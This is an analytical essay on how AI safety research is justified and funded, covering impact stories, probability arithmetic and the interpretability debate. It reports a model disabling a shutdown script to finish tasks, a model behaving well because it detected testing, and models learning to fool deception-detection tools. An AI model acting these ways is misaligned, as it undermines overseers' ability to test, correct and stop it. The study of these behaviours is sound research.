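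Political policies are more like research agendas than zips are, because they also work through many people and institutions. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then to explain how two of them work. Afterwards, the average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among the 87 people who gave their position before and after explaining, the average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a possible 3.

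In a second experiment, 47 people explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their own positions. Listing reasons lowered people's ratings of their own understanding less than explaining did, and it left their positions unchanged. In a third experiment, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or donate to a campaign group. Among people with the strongest opinions, those who had explained how a policy works were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons. If this carried over to research, a researcher who had to explain a weak pathway would become less committed to it.

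The effect on opinions did not replicate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment with 306 people and again with 405, and repeated the third with 343. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were no more moderate, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's record of replication attempts, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists another failed replication, by Walker and colleagues in 2023.

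There is therefore good evidence that explaining a mechanism shows people gaps in their understanding, but only weak evidence that they then change their minds. Neither result settles whether the same is true of researchers, because the participants were explaining zips and tax policies. A researcher who finds a gap in a project's pathway has far more time and reason to act on it than somebody completing an online survey, and moderating a political opinion is different from choosing a better project. Anyone who claims that written accounts improve research choices still needs other evidence.

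Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. An application form that asks why a project is important therefore invites justification, and could leave an applicant more attached to a bad idea. Asking applicants what would have to happen, step by step, between the result and a safer AI system is closer to the task that lowered people's confidence in their understanding.

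### When a plausible account misleads

A short account could also create the false confidence it is supposed to remove. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists have illusions of understanding too, and that a plausible explanation can stop them looking for a better one. Their example is a plan to dispose of nuclear waste by firing it at the sun. Sending the waste out of the solar system is much easier, but hitting the sun seems easy because the sun is so massive that the waste should just fall in. A reader would find that explanation short, clear and convincing.

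Heck (2026) replies in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientists can uncover such illusions with methods such as formal models and preregistration, which means recording a hypothesis and a method of testing it before collecting the data. An impact story could also include a prediction recorded in advance. For example, the incident database proposal could include a prediction that at least two regulators will cite the database within three years. If none does, the account was wrong about a step that mattered. Predictions like this are harder to make for theoretical work, but a researcher can usually still name an outcome that would be disappointing.

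### The dispute over diagrams

Charities and foundations often draw a theory of change as a diagram, with boxes for activities and outcomes and arrows for causes. Research organisations in the effective altruism movement disagree about whether they should do the same.

The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure and improve wellbeing, found the process painful but useful. One staff member thought that colleagues would otherwise have had different plans in mind. The institute then surveyed some of the people it hoped to influence, asking what worried them about measures of wellbeing and what evidence would make them more likely to use one. It based its research agenda on their answers. In this case, writing the pathway down changed which questions researchers studied, although this is the institute's own account and nobody knows what it would have studied otherwise.

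A researcher at a small organisation was more sceptical, arguing that people hired for their ability to set priorities already think about paths to impact every day. The researcher found writing those paths down tedious and thought the resulting document was too simple to help such people. The researcher preferred to have one person write up what could be improved and then discuss the hardest questions with core staff.

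The reply was that everyday judgement works for decisions people are prompted to make, such as whether to accept an invitation to speak, but that people don't notice other decisions until it is too late. Some managers decided to evaluate a programme several years after it began, and found that nobody had recorded how the participants were doing at the start. Writing a plan would probably have led someone to consider what to record. The reply is persuasive about measurement, but it does not show that the plan has to be a diagram.

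Diagrams can also leave out important connections. Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group, published one without arrows from each activity to its results, partly because so many arrows would have cluttered the page. At one large American foundation, senior managers wanted everything in diagrams, and staff filled whole pages with small boxes that few people would read. A consultant who saw this still thought diagrams were useful but suggested a limit of about twenty boxes. A few paragraphs of prose would avoid some of these problems, because it is hard to write a sentence about two events without saying how they are connected.

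### The cost to curiosity

Another objection is that thinking about impact makes people worse at research. Some defenders of curiosity cite the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for the view that fields aimed directly at practical problems usually make little progress. They contrast twentieth-century physics, where theoretical questions produced a growing body of knowledge, with nutrition research, which has concentrated on what people should eat. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Ken Stanley and Joel Lehman similarly argue that people innovate best by pursuing what interests them.

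The physicist Richard Feynman got stuck when he tried to think of important problems, and recovered by playing with the mathematics of physical puzzles. Some researchers who want to reduce large risks report something similar. One found that worrying about impact made them averse to thinking up new projects at all. An organiser of programmes for these researchers complained that some of them spend up to a fifth of their best hours on metrics and explicit planning.

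These examples are selective, since people tell stories about the playful physicists who succeeded. Curiosity can also lead a whole field towards the problems its tools can solve. One view is that virologists were curious about questions suited to molecular biology and paid too little attention to how viruses travel through the air, which mattered a great deal for stopping a pandemic. Some of their experiments made viruses more dangerous. It is reasonable to demand an explicit account of such work when an experiment could do serious harm, and to be more relaxed otherwise. In AI safety, that demand would apply to research likely to make AI systems more capable.

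The objection is strongest against constant attention to impact. Spending an hour on Coefficient Giving's expression of interest before a year's work leaves plenty of time for curiosity. One person found it stressful to assess their impact more than a couple of times a year, but useful to set priorities every day. A funder can also do some of the writing by explaining why it expects a field to matter, as Open Philanthropy did in its 2025 technical call. The funder could then pay people to solve whatever problems in that field interest them, as long as the work is unlikely to do harm.

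### Requiring an account and ranking by it

A funder can require every applicant to write an account of impact without giving more money to those who write the most convincing ones. The argument supports requiring these accounts much better than it supports ranking applicants by them.

An account can help a critic find a bad assumption, or help its author notice a gap, even if nobody scores it. To rank projects by their accounts, a funder must also assume that projects with better accounts are better projects. None of the four premises includes this assumption. The second comes closest, but it concerns projects with no account, and the invented example above shows how it can fail. Applicants also have reason to exaggerate, and reviewers may be poor at predicting which research will succeed.

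Ranking can also weaken the benefits of writing. An applicant who knows that a confident story will win the grant has a reason to hide any gap that writing the account exposed. Giving marks for candour, as MATS did, may reduce this problem.

A ranking also depends on what the funder counts as impact. A commenter on *A lot of EA-orientated research doesn’t seem sufficiently focused on impact* described applying to a university fund for travel money during a PhD. The fund paid for a poster at a conference of 35 people. The next year, the applicant asked for money to present to government decision-makers and had a plain account of how the trip might affect policy. The fund refused because the event was not an academic conference and so did not meet its impact criteria.

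The argument supports only a modest requirement. A mathematician could meet it by writing that a theorem might show engineers which training methods cannot produce a safe system, that it is unclear how they would use it, and that the project should stop if nobody has applied the theorem to a real model within five years. This account would probably rank below a proposal for a probe that a developer has already agreed to test, but it would still give critics specific claims to dispute.

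## One chain or many weak pathways

The probe that a developer has agreed to test has one fairly likely pathway to lower risk, while other projects have several unlikely ones. The probe's impact is easier to explain, but the other projects may be just as likely to help. The comparison depends on how many pathways each project has, how many steps each pathway takes, and whether the pathways would fail together.

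### The arithmetic

Suppose a project helps only if every step in a chain succeeds. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step has succeeded. For the probe, the steps might be that it works on the developer's newest agent, that the developer keeps running it, and that it stops an agent that would otherwise have caused a disaster. If each step has a probability of 0.6, an invented and rather generous figure, the chain succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

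Now suppose another project has eight pathways and any one of them would be enough. The project fails only if all eight fail, so its chance of success is one minus the product of the failure probabilities:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

If eight pathways each have a 0.03 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97⁸, which is also about 0.216. This assumes that the pathways are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the estimates for the others. A reviewer who saw only one of these pathways would probably dismiss it.

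If a critic proves that one step of the chain is impossible, that project's chance of success falls to zero. Ruling out one of the other project's eight pathways lowers its chance of success only to 0.192, and ruling out six still leaves 0.059.

### Pathways that fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. All eight pathways might need the same thing, such as company leaders who are willing to act on bad news. Call the chance of this shared condition c. If each pathway keeps its overall chance of 0.03, it must have a chance of 0.03/c when the condition holds, and no chance otherwise. The total is then

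P(at least one) = c × [1 − (1 − 0.03/c)⁸]

| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of each pathway if the condition holds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No shared condition | 0.03 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.195 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.094 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.030 |

In the last row, the eight pathways always succeed or fail together, so the project effectively has only one. But a shared condition that has a 50% chance of holding lowers the project's chance of success very little. A funder therefore only needs to look for shared assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

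The average number of pathways that succeed is 0.24 in every row. When the shared condition is unlikely, there is less chance that any pathway succeeds, but when one does, others tend to succeed with it. This clustering makes no difference on average if each success lowers the risk by a further amount. It matters a great deal if the pathways are eight ways of catching the same dangerous model, because catching it twice is no better than catching it once.

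### Size, harm and time

These figures leave out how much good a success would do. Suppose a successful probe would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and each successful weak pathway would lower it by a tenth of a point. Multiplying chance by size, the probe's expected reduction is 0.216 points. The eight weak pathways together give 0.024 points, a ninth as much, although both projects have the same chance of achieving something. The weak pathways could also come out ahead, since changing the habits of a whole industry might matter more than one company's probe.

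Some pathways do harm. Safety research can also make AI systems more capable in general, a side effect called a capabilities externality. If the project with eight pathways also has a 5% chance of raising the risk by half a point, its expected harm is 0.025 points, slightly more than its total expected benefit. Counting only the benefits can therefore make a project that is harmful on balance look helpful.

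Chains also tend to take longer, because a later step often can't begin until an earlier one has finished. Suppose the three steps of the probe project take two years each, while the eight pathways run side by side and take two years altogether. Suppose also that each year there is a fixed chance that AI becomes so powerful that further research comes too late. If that chance is 15%, the probe project's chance of succeeding in time falls from 0.216 to 0.081, about half the other project's chance, which falls to 0.156. If it is 30%, the probe project's chance falls to 0.025, about a quarter of the other project's 0.106.

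Forecasts of AI progress differ enough to change which project looks better. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. These forecasts are for different events, but a six-year chain would probably finish too late if the deadline were 2028 and years early if it were 2040.

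Neither date is a strict deadline. People could still use safety research after AI matches human ability, and AI systems could complete some of the later steps faster than people would. Researchers can also shorten a chain by overlapping its steps, for instance by agreeing with a developer on how it will use a probe while they are still building the probe.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

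Each step added to a chain can only lower its probability, yet it often makes the story more persuasive. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example from a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where they had questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland.

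An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. A similar question about a 30% fall in American oil consumption produced a smaller effect, with estimates of 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in prices and 0.22% for the fall alone.

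Tversky and Kahneman found the same error when one person answered both questions. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these students, 65% gave a higher percentage for the second, narrower group. So the error can occur even without a difference in information like the one between the two earlier groups, where the question about Poland reminded one group of a way that relations might break down and the other may not have thought of it.

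The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% of students made the error. When students also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before considering the combination, only 11% did. A grantmaker could similarly ask an applicant to imagine 100 projects like this one and estimate how many would produce a working probe, how many of those probes a developer would run, and so on.

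Tversky and Kahneman also warned that when people judge probabilities by imagining scenarios, an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps tends to seem more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A reviewer who relied on intuition would therefore probably prefer the probe to the project with eight pathways, even though both have a 0.216 chance.

### Multiplying too many doubts

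People who have learned to distrust detailed stories may overcorrect. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticised the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver named six stages Trump had to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2%. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

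Yudkowsky identified three mistakes that people tend to make when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They estimate each stage from their current beliefs instead of imagining what they would believe if the earlier stages had succeeded. They treat a stage as necessary when there are ways around it. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so any event looks unlikely once it is split into enough stages. For example, if someone divides an event with a true probability of 0.9 into 24 stages and cautiously gives each one 0.95, the event appears to have a probability of only 0.29.

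It is easy to make the same mistakes about the incident database's seven-step route from a company's report to repairs at other companies. A sceptic who gave each step a 50% chance would give the whole route less than a 1% chance. But a regulator is quite likely to adopt a rule that a parliamentary inquiry has already recommended. If the steps have chances of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole route has an almost 10% chance. Even that may be too low, because a regulator could read the original newspaper story and act without waiting for an inquiry.

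The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and all three mistakes concern the numbers that people put into it, so Yudkowsky went too far in recommending that people never use this style of reasoning. One reader who had taken part in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends a model that estimated whether cryonics would work, which Yudkowsky had called ridiculous. He had wanted the answer to be yes and had decided in advance what probability would justify signing up. He argues that listing the steps makes forecasters think them through and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go better than they do.

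Listing many pathways can lead to the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each of many alternatives makes almost any outcome look likely. If twenty independent pathways each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. At 5% each, it is 64%. Few people could tell whether a speculative pathway has a 1% or a 5% chance. The mistake is also harder to spot than Silver's, because people usually just say there are many ways to succeed, without writing down the numbers.

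### Twenty stories about interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has one of the longest lists of impact stories in AI safety. Much of the debate concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network by identifying the parts and computations behind its behaviour. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 20 arguments for why this research would reduce existential risk.

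Some entries are short technical chains, such as auditing a trained model for signs of deception and releasing it only if researchers find none. Others rely on social effects. Rival developers might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems, and regulators could write stricter rules if companies had tools to meet them. One entry is the argument that the field may not need a theory of impact at all, since it is hard to imagine a world in which understanding these systems would not help.

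Nanda admitted that some entries overlapped substantially and that he had not tried to keep the list short. Several came from Evan Hubinger's essay *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, so the entries are not the work of 20 people who independently reached the same conclusion.

A more serious problem is that many of the stories depend on the same condition. By a rough count, nine of the 20 need a tool that can reliably tell whether a capable model is misaligned. These include auditing a finished model, stopping a bad training run early, setting industry norms, and giving regulators something to enforce. If each of the nine had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 24%. If all nine needed the same tool and there was only a 10% chance that anyone would build it, that chance would be just under 10%. These numbers are invented, but the second calculation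 is closer to how the stories work.

Other entries require less success from the research. Researchers might find an example of a feared failure inside a real model and use it to convince sceptics, even if they could not detect such failures reliably. The research might also have the diffuse effect of making engineers more aware of how little they understand.

Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the stories out of ten. The highest-rated story was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research, followed by auditing for deception. All five stories about cooperation, norms, regulation and culture ranked in the bottom eight, with regulation and cooperation last. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously, and they may reflect what appealed to a group of technical researchers more than which pathways are most likely.

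Two pathways can also interfere with each other. Nanda favoured using interpretability to audit finished models. A model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even one that hid its intentions well in its output might not be able to hide them from the auditor. Others preferred to use the tools during training to steer the model away from deception. But training a model to satisfy a tool can teach it to fool the tool, and an audit with the same tool would then be worthless. A developer who wanted to do both would need a different method for each.

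Rohin Shah compared these two pathways by counting the conditions each required. For an audit to help by giving the world more time, people must already be uncertain about the danger, the findings must convince most of them, and the extra time must make the difference. A tool used in training helps as long as the model would otherwise have become deceptive and the tool prevents it. Shah preferred the training pathway, though he noted that the probabilities matter as well as the number of conditions. A year later, he thought he had undersold audits by leaving out another pathway, in which a developer known to audit its models deeply might also make its rivals less inclined to race.

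### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. His most common complaint was that interpretability was "not the most direct way" to reach the goal. He argued that people who wanted developers to cooperate should work on governance, and that people who wanted to find misbehaviour should test what models do. Without looking inside the models, researchers had discovered the prompts that made chatbots ignore their safety training.

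Segerie was especially doubtful about detecting deception, which he considered the main motive for the research. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability technology, of which only the top two offered any way to deal with deceptive models. Segerie thought the field had reached level two. He also thought it hopeless to list all of a model's internal features and look for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises guns in photographs.

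Segerie's objection that interpretability is a less direct way to reach a goal does not show that it can't help reach it. Suppose interpretability has a 3% chance of achieving each of eight goals, while a specialised project for each goal has a 5% chance. The specialised project is the better choice for every goal, but if the chances are independent, interpretability has a 21.6% chance of achieving at least one, against 5% for any one specialised project. Segerie would reply that a funder should pursue each goal separately, since it is very hard to optimise for several at once. If the same money could pay for all eight specialised projects, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 34%. So his argument depends on costs, which neither he nor Nanda estimated.

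He also argued that supporters need to explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, not just list the benefits. Interpretability could give developers a false sense of control or make a company's other work look responsible. It could also speed up AI. As evidence, Segerie cited research on induction heads, the parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns, because that research had led to better model designs. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the same discovery as a success, in reply to people who think the field has produced nothing useful. Whether it counts as a benefit or a harm depends on the funder's goals.

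A field can have good impact stories and still attract too many people for other reasons. Segerie reports that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were on interpretability. He recalled choosing interpretability himself, "without asking too many questions", because he wanted to use his background in mathematics and machine learning.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that such a broad attack must show that the research makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. That is hard to show, because removing six of eight independent pathways still leaves almost a 6% chance of success, which could matter a lot for existential risk. But if the remaining two pathways need the same unlikely tool, the remaining case for the research may be weak.

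Richard Ngo rejected the whole method in a comment on Segerie's post. He argued that major breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. If so, any list of pathways is incomplete and the formula's total is too low. A funder could add an entry for unforeseen benefits, but researchers in every field could claim such benefits, and unforeseen harms would need an entry too. Ngo's argument is a reason to fund some open-ended science, but it helps much less in choosing interpretability over another science.

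### What sparse autoencoders taught Google DeepMind

Nanda later moved to Google DeepMind, where he runs the mechanistic interpretability team. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites another model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to a concept people can recognise. If this worked for any activity in any model, it would make many of the stories on Nanda's list easier to achieve.

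*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. The rewritten activity never quite matched the original, and the error showed no sign of going away. The team had found designs that reduced the error but could not say how small it needed to be. Its prediction that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data turned out to be largely false. Results were similarly poor for making a model forget what it had learned.

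Sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. An explanation's plausibility is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, for much the same reason that a scenario's detail is weak evidence that it will happen.

Sparse autoencoders had helped researchers notice things they were not looking for, including a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model, so the team did not conclude that the method was useless. But when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, they usually did better by building a dataset for the purpose.

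The team now recommends starting with a specific obstacle to making AGI go well and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that would show progress towards removing that obstacle. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0%, but largely because the model often detected that it was being tested and then behaved well. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of prompts, derived a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

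This is a counterexample to Segerie's claim that any goal is probably easier to reach without interpretability. The impact story is also short. The technique makes a safety test more accurate, so a developer is less likely to release a dangerous model by mistake. Like the probe story, it still has a social step.

Another of the team's examples supports Segerie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need any method that examined its internals.

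Nanda's own expectations have changed too. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, describes a move away from hoping to fully reverse-engineer AI models and towards the more modest aim of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps. Nanda has traded a small chance of a very large benefit for a better chance of a moderate one.

Timelines were part of the reason. The team was unsure when AGI would arrive, but thought arrival within two to five years was likely enough that it especially valued work that would pay off in that period. It also argued that research with quick feedback progresses faster even if AGI is 20 years away, so its recommendation does not depend entirely on short timelines.

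Ngo objected again in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to pursue it. But it thinks too many researchers already do so because they enjoy it, and suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress.

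### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao argues that this would help people tell a scheming model from a harmless one when both behave the same way. It would also let them see why a safety method works, and therefore whether it is likely to keep working on future systems very different from today's.

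As evidence of progress, Gao compares the team's work with a well-known result from 2022. Researchers had explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit, a set of connected parts, that included more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trains new models that are easier to understand, and has not yet explained an existing model in this way. Gao also reports that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing measures of understanding.

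The chain from here to a safer frontier model is long. Gao hopes researchers can produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. One commenter thought no one could fully understand a large model, because it has more detail than a person can keep in mind and any part might contain something that invalidates the explanation. Another was more hopeful, but defined a promising agenda as one that could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

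Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but argues for pursuing it because the payoff would be large. Suppose an ambitious project to achieve it has a 2% chance of success and would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points, for an expected reduction of 0.1 points. Suppose a pragmatic project has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points, for an expected reduction of 0.05. The ambitious project is twice as good if time doesn't matter. But if it takes ten years, the pragmatic one takes two, and each year there is a 15% chance that it becomes too late for research to help, the expected reductions fall to about 0.02 and 0.036, and the pragmatic project is better. If AI systems could do most of the ambitious project's research and finish it in three years, that project would be better again.

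Results from 2026 have not settled the dispute. In January, *AlgZoo* presented neural networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still uninterpreted. Frontier models are many millions of times larger, which suggests that the ambitious programme has a long way to go. The same month, *Reading Between the Layers* reported progress with activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles generalised better when they could read several layers at once.

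*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the move away from trying to understand models. If researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler ones on a practical test, the methods they keep may not explain anything. Methods that describe a model's activity in words may also report thoughts the model never had, which could falsely reassure or alarm a developer.

### Robustness or rationalisation

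A long list of impact stories could mean that a field is useful for many purposes, or that people who enjoy the research keep thinking of reasons to continue. Nanda wrote his list in one to three hours. If enthusiasts for almost any field could do the same, the length of the list is hardly evidence of usefulness. Suppose that 90% of useful fields and 80% of useless ones could produce such a list. Seeing the list should raise a 50% estimate that the field is useful to only 53%.

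Looking back, Nanda thought the list had shown that interpretability could help in many ways, and that it was better to have several in mind than to plan backwards from one fragile story. That is reasonable, though the number of separate ways is probably closer to five than to 20 once you account for overlapping stories and shared conditions.

How people respond when a story fails is better evidence. If they replace every failed story with a new one and remain just as enthusiastic, the stories were probably never the reason for their enthusiasm. The Google DeepMind team's record is mixed. It reported that its prediction about sparse autoencoders had mostly failed, and it stopped prioritizing them despite its earlier investment in them. But it also concluded that researchers with its skills should keep working on AI safety under a broader set of impact stories. A commenter who had doubted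 mechanistic interpretability for years called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

The team's new stories are easier to test than many of the old ones, which is some reason to trust them more. Nanda's list could have had the same advantage if it had included, for each entry, a result that would count against it. For sparse autoencoders, one such result might have been that classifiers built on them do no better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data.

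## Contributing factors without a direct path to catastrophe

Most entries on Nanda's list of impact stories lead to a recognisable event, such as an auditor finding signs of deception or a regulator enforcing a rule. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that some of the most useful work leads to no such event. They thought that asking how research directly reduces existential risk was well meant, but that the question leaves out causes that are remote or indirect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made much the same case. Put as premises, it runs:

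1. Accidents in complex systems come from many factors that affect one another.
2. A researcher who must link a project directly to a failure has to describe a linear chain of causes.
3. Some of the most important factors, such as safety culture, incentives, competition and the cost of safety features, do not fit into such a chain.
4. Researchers can influence these factors.

Therefore, a rule that every project must show a direct link will exclude some of the most valuable research.

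Contributing factors affect safety in fairly ordinary ways. Developers are more likely to include a safety feature if it is cheap. If a company rewards only gains in capability, its engineers have little reason to spend time on safety, and managers with a close competitor have a reason to ignore troubling signs. Operators who hear too many false alarms stop responding to them, so a more accurate monitor can help even if nobody knows which real alarm they would otherwise have missed. Hendrycks and Woodside also value work on some technical problems partly because it shapes researchers' habits. Work on reliability, for instance, trains people to think about rare failures, whereas improving accuracy in typical cases does not.

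### One accident, described twice

The first premise comes from research on industrial accidents. According to Cooke's summary in *Learning from Incidents* (2003), the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is that complex systems inevitably produce accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which managers, regulators and engineers must each keep the level below them within safe limits.

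The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows what this approach adds. The accident can be described as a simple chain of events. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat protection on the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, it overheated and broke up, killing all seven astronauts, as AFP reported in *Official inquiry accuses NASA managers over Columbia disaster* (2003).

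The Board thought that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. NASA had relied on past success instead of testing why equipment did not meet its specifications. Organisational barriers blocked important safety information and discouraged professional disagreement, while an informal chain of command made decisions outside the rules. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* also quotes the Board as listing years of limited resources and schedule pressure among the causes.

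These factors probably reinforced each other. A tight schedule gave managers a reason to tolerate foam loss. Each safe landing made their tolerance look justified, which made it harder for engineers to argue against it. This loop would be difficult to draw as a single chain of causes and effects.

Seventeen years earlier, the shuttle Challenger had broken up shortly after launch because a seal in a booster rocket failed. The physical causes of the two accidents had almost nothing in common, but the Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. A better safety culture might have saved both shuttles, whereas fixing the seal or the foam could have saved only one.

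Leveson gives another example in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had a blowout preventer, a device for sealing the well in an emergency, with duplicate parts for reliability. Reliability calculations usually assume that parts fail independently, but pressure to save time and money led to poor maintenance and delayed battery replacement, which weakened the whole device at once. Eight pathways that all depend on one unlikely condition have the same problem.

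Chains of events are still useful for explaining some failures. Leveson (2004) accepted that they work well for relatively simple systems and for failures of physical components, and Leveson's model keeps them as a special case. If a probe misses a deceptive agent because of a coding error, a chain may describe the failure well.

The second premise is weaker than the first. A funder can ask how a project would lower risk without asking for a single root cause, and an applicant can describe a feedback loop in a paragraph. One reader of Hendrycks and Woodside's essay pointed out that epidemiologists routinely break nonlinear systems into parts and use equations to recombine them. The premise is true of a funder who insists on a short causal chain ending in a named failure. Coefficient Giving asked only for a plausible strategy, and ARM Fund says it will consider less direct theories of change.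 But MATS's marking scheme, which began with a specific threat model, came closer to the rule that Hendrycks and Woodside oppose.

### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

Hendrycks and Woodside compare these factors to smoking. Many smokers never get cancer, and a smoker who does might have got it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in every 100 smokers and 2 in every 100 otherwise similar non-smokers get a certain cancer. Smoking then accounts for about 18 of the 20 cases, but doctors can't tell which 18. Similarly, fewer children die in richer countries, but we usually can't credit a particular child's survival to national wealth.

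In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie explained what it means to call a contributing factor a cause. In his example, investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. But the three conditions together were enough, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short circuit.

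Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition. It is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions, and the set as a whole is *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y,

P happens if and only if (A and X) or Y

and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the example, A is the short circuit, X is the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and Y covers every other way the fire could have started. To say that A caused this particular fire is usually to claim also that A and X were both present and that nothing in Y was.

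The safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes in *The Field Guide* (2017) that accidents result from several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". This describes the factors within one set that together cause an accident. A diffuse factor belongs to many such sets. NASA's tolerance of warning signs (A) combined with falling foam (X₁) in the Columbia accident and with a faulty seal (X₂) in the Challenger accident, so the formula becomes (A and X₁) or (A and X₂) or Y, where Y stands for the sets that don't include A.

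A diffuse factor can matter more than a direct one. Suppose there are 50 independent ways for an AI catastrophe to happen, each with a 0.2% chance, for a total risk of about 9.5%. A technical fix that removes one of them lowers the total by about 0.18 percentage points. A change in safety culture that makes each of them a tenth less likely lowers it by about 0.91 points, five times as much. Supporters of that change could never identify a particular catastrophe it had prevented, but they could argue for it without listing the 50 ways.

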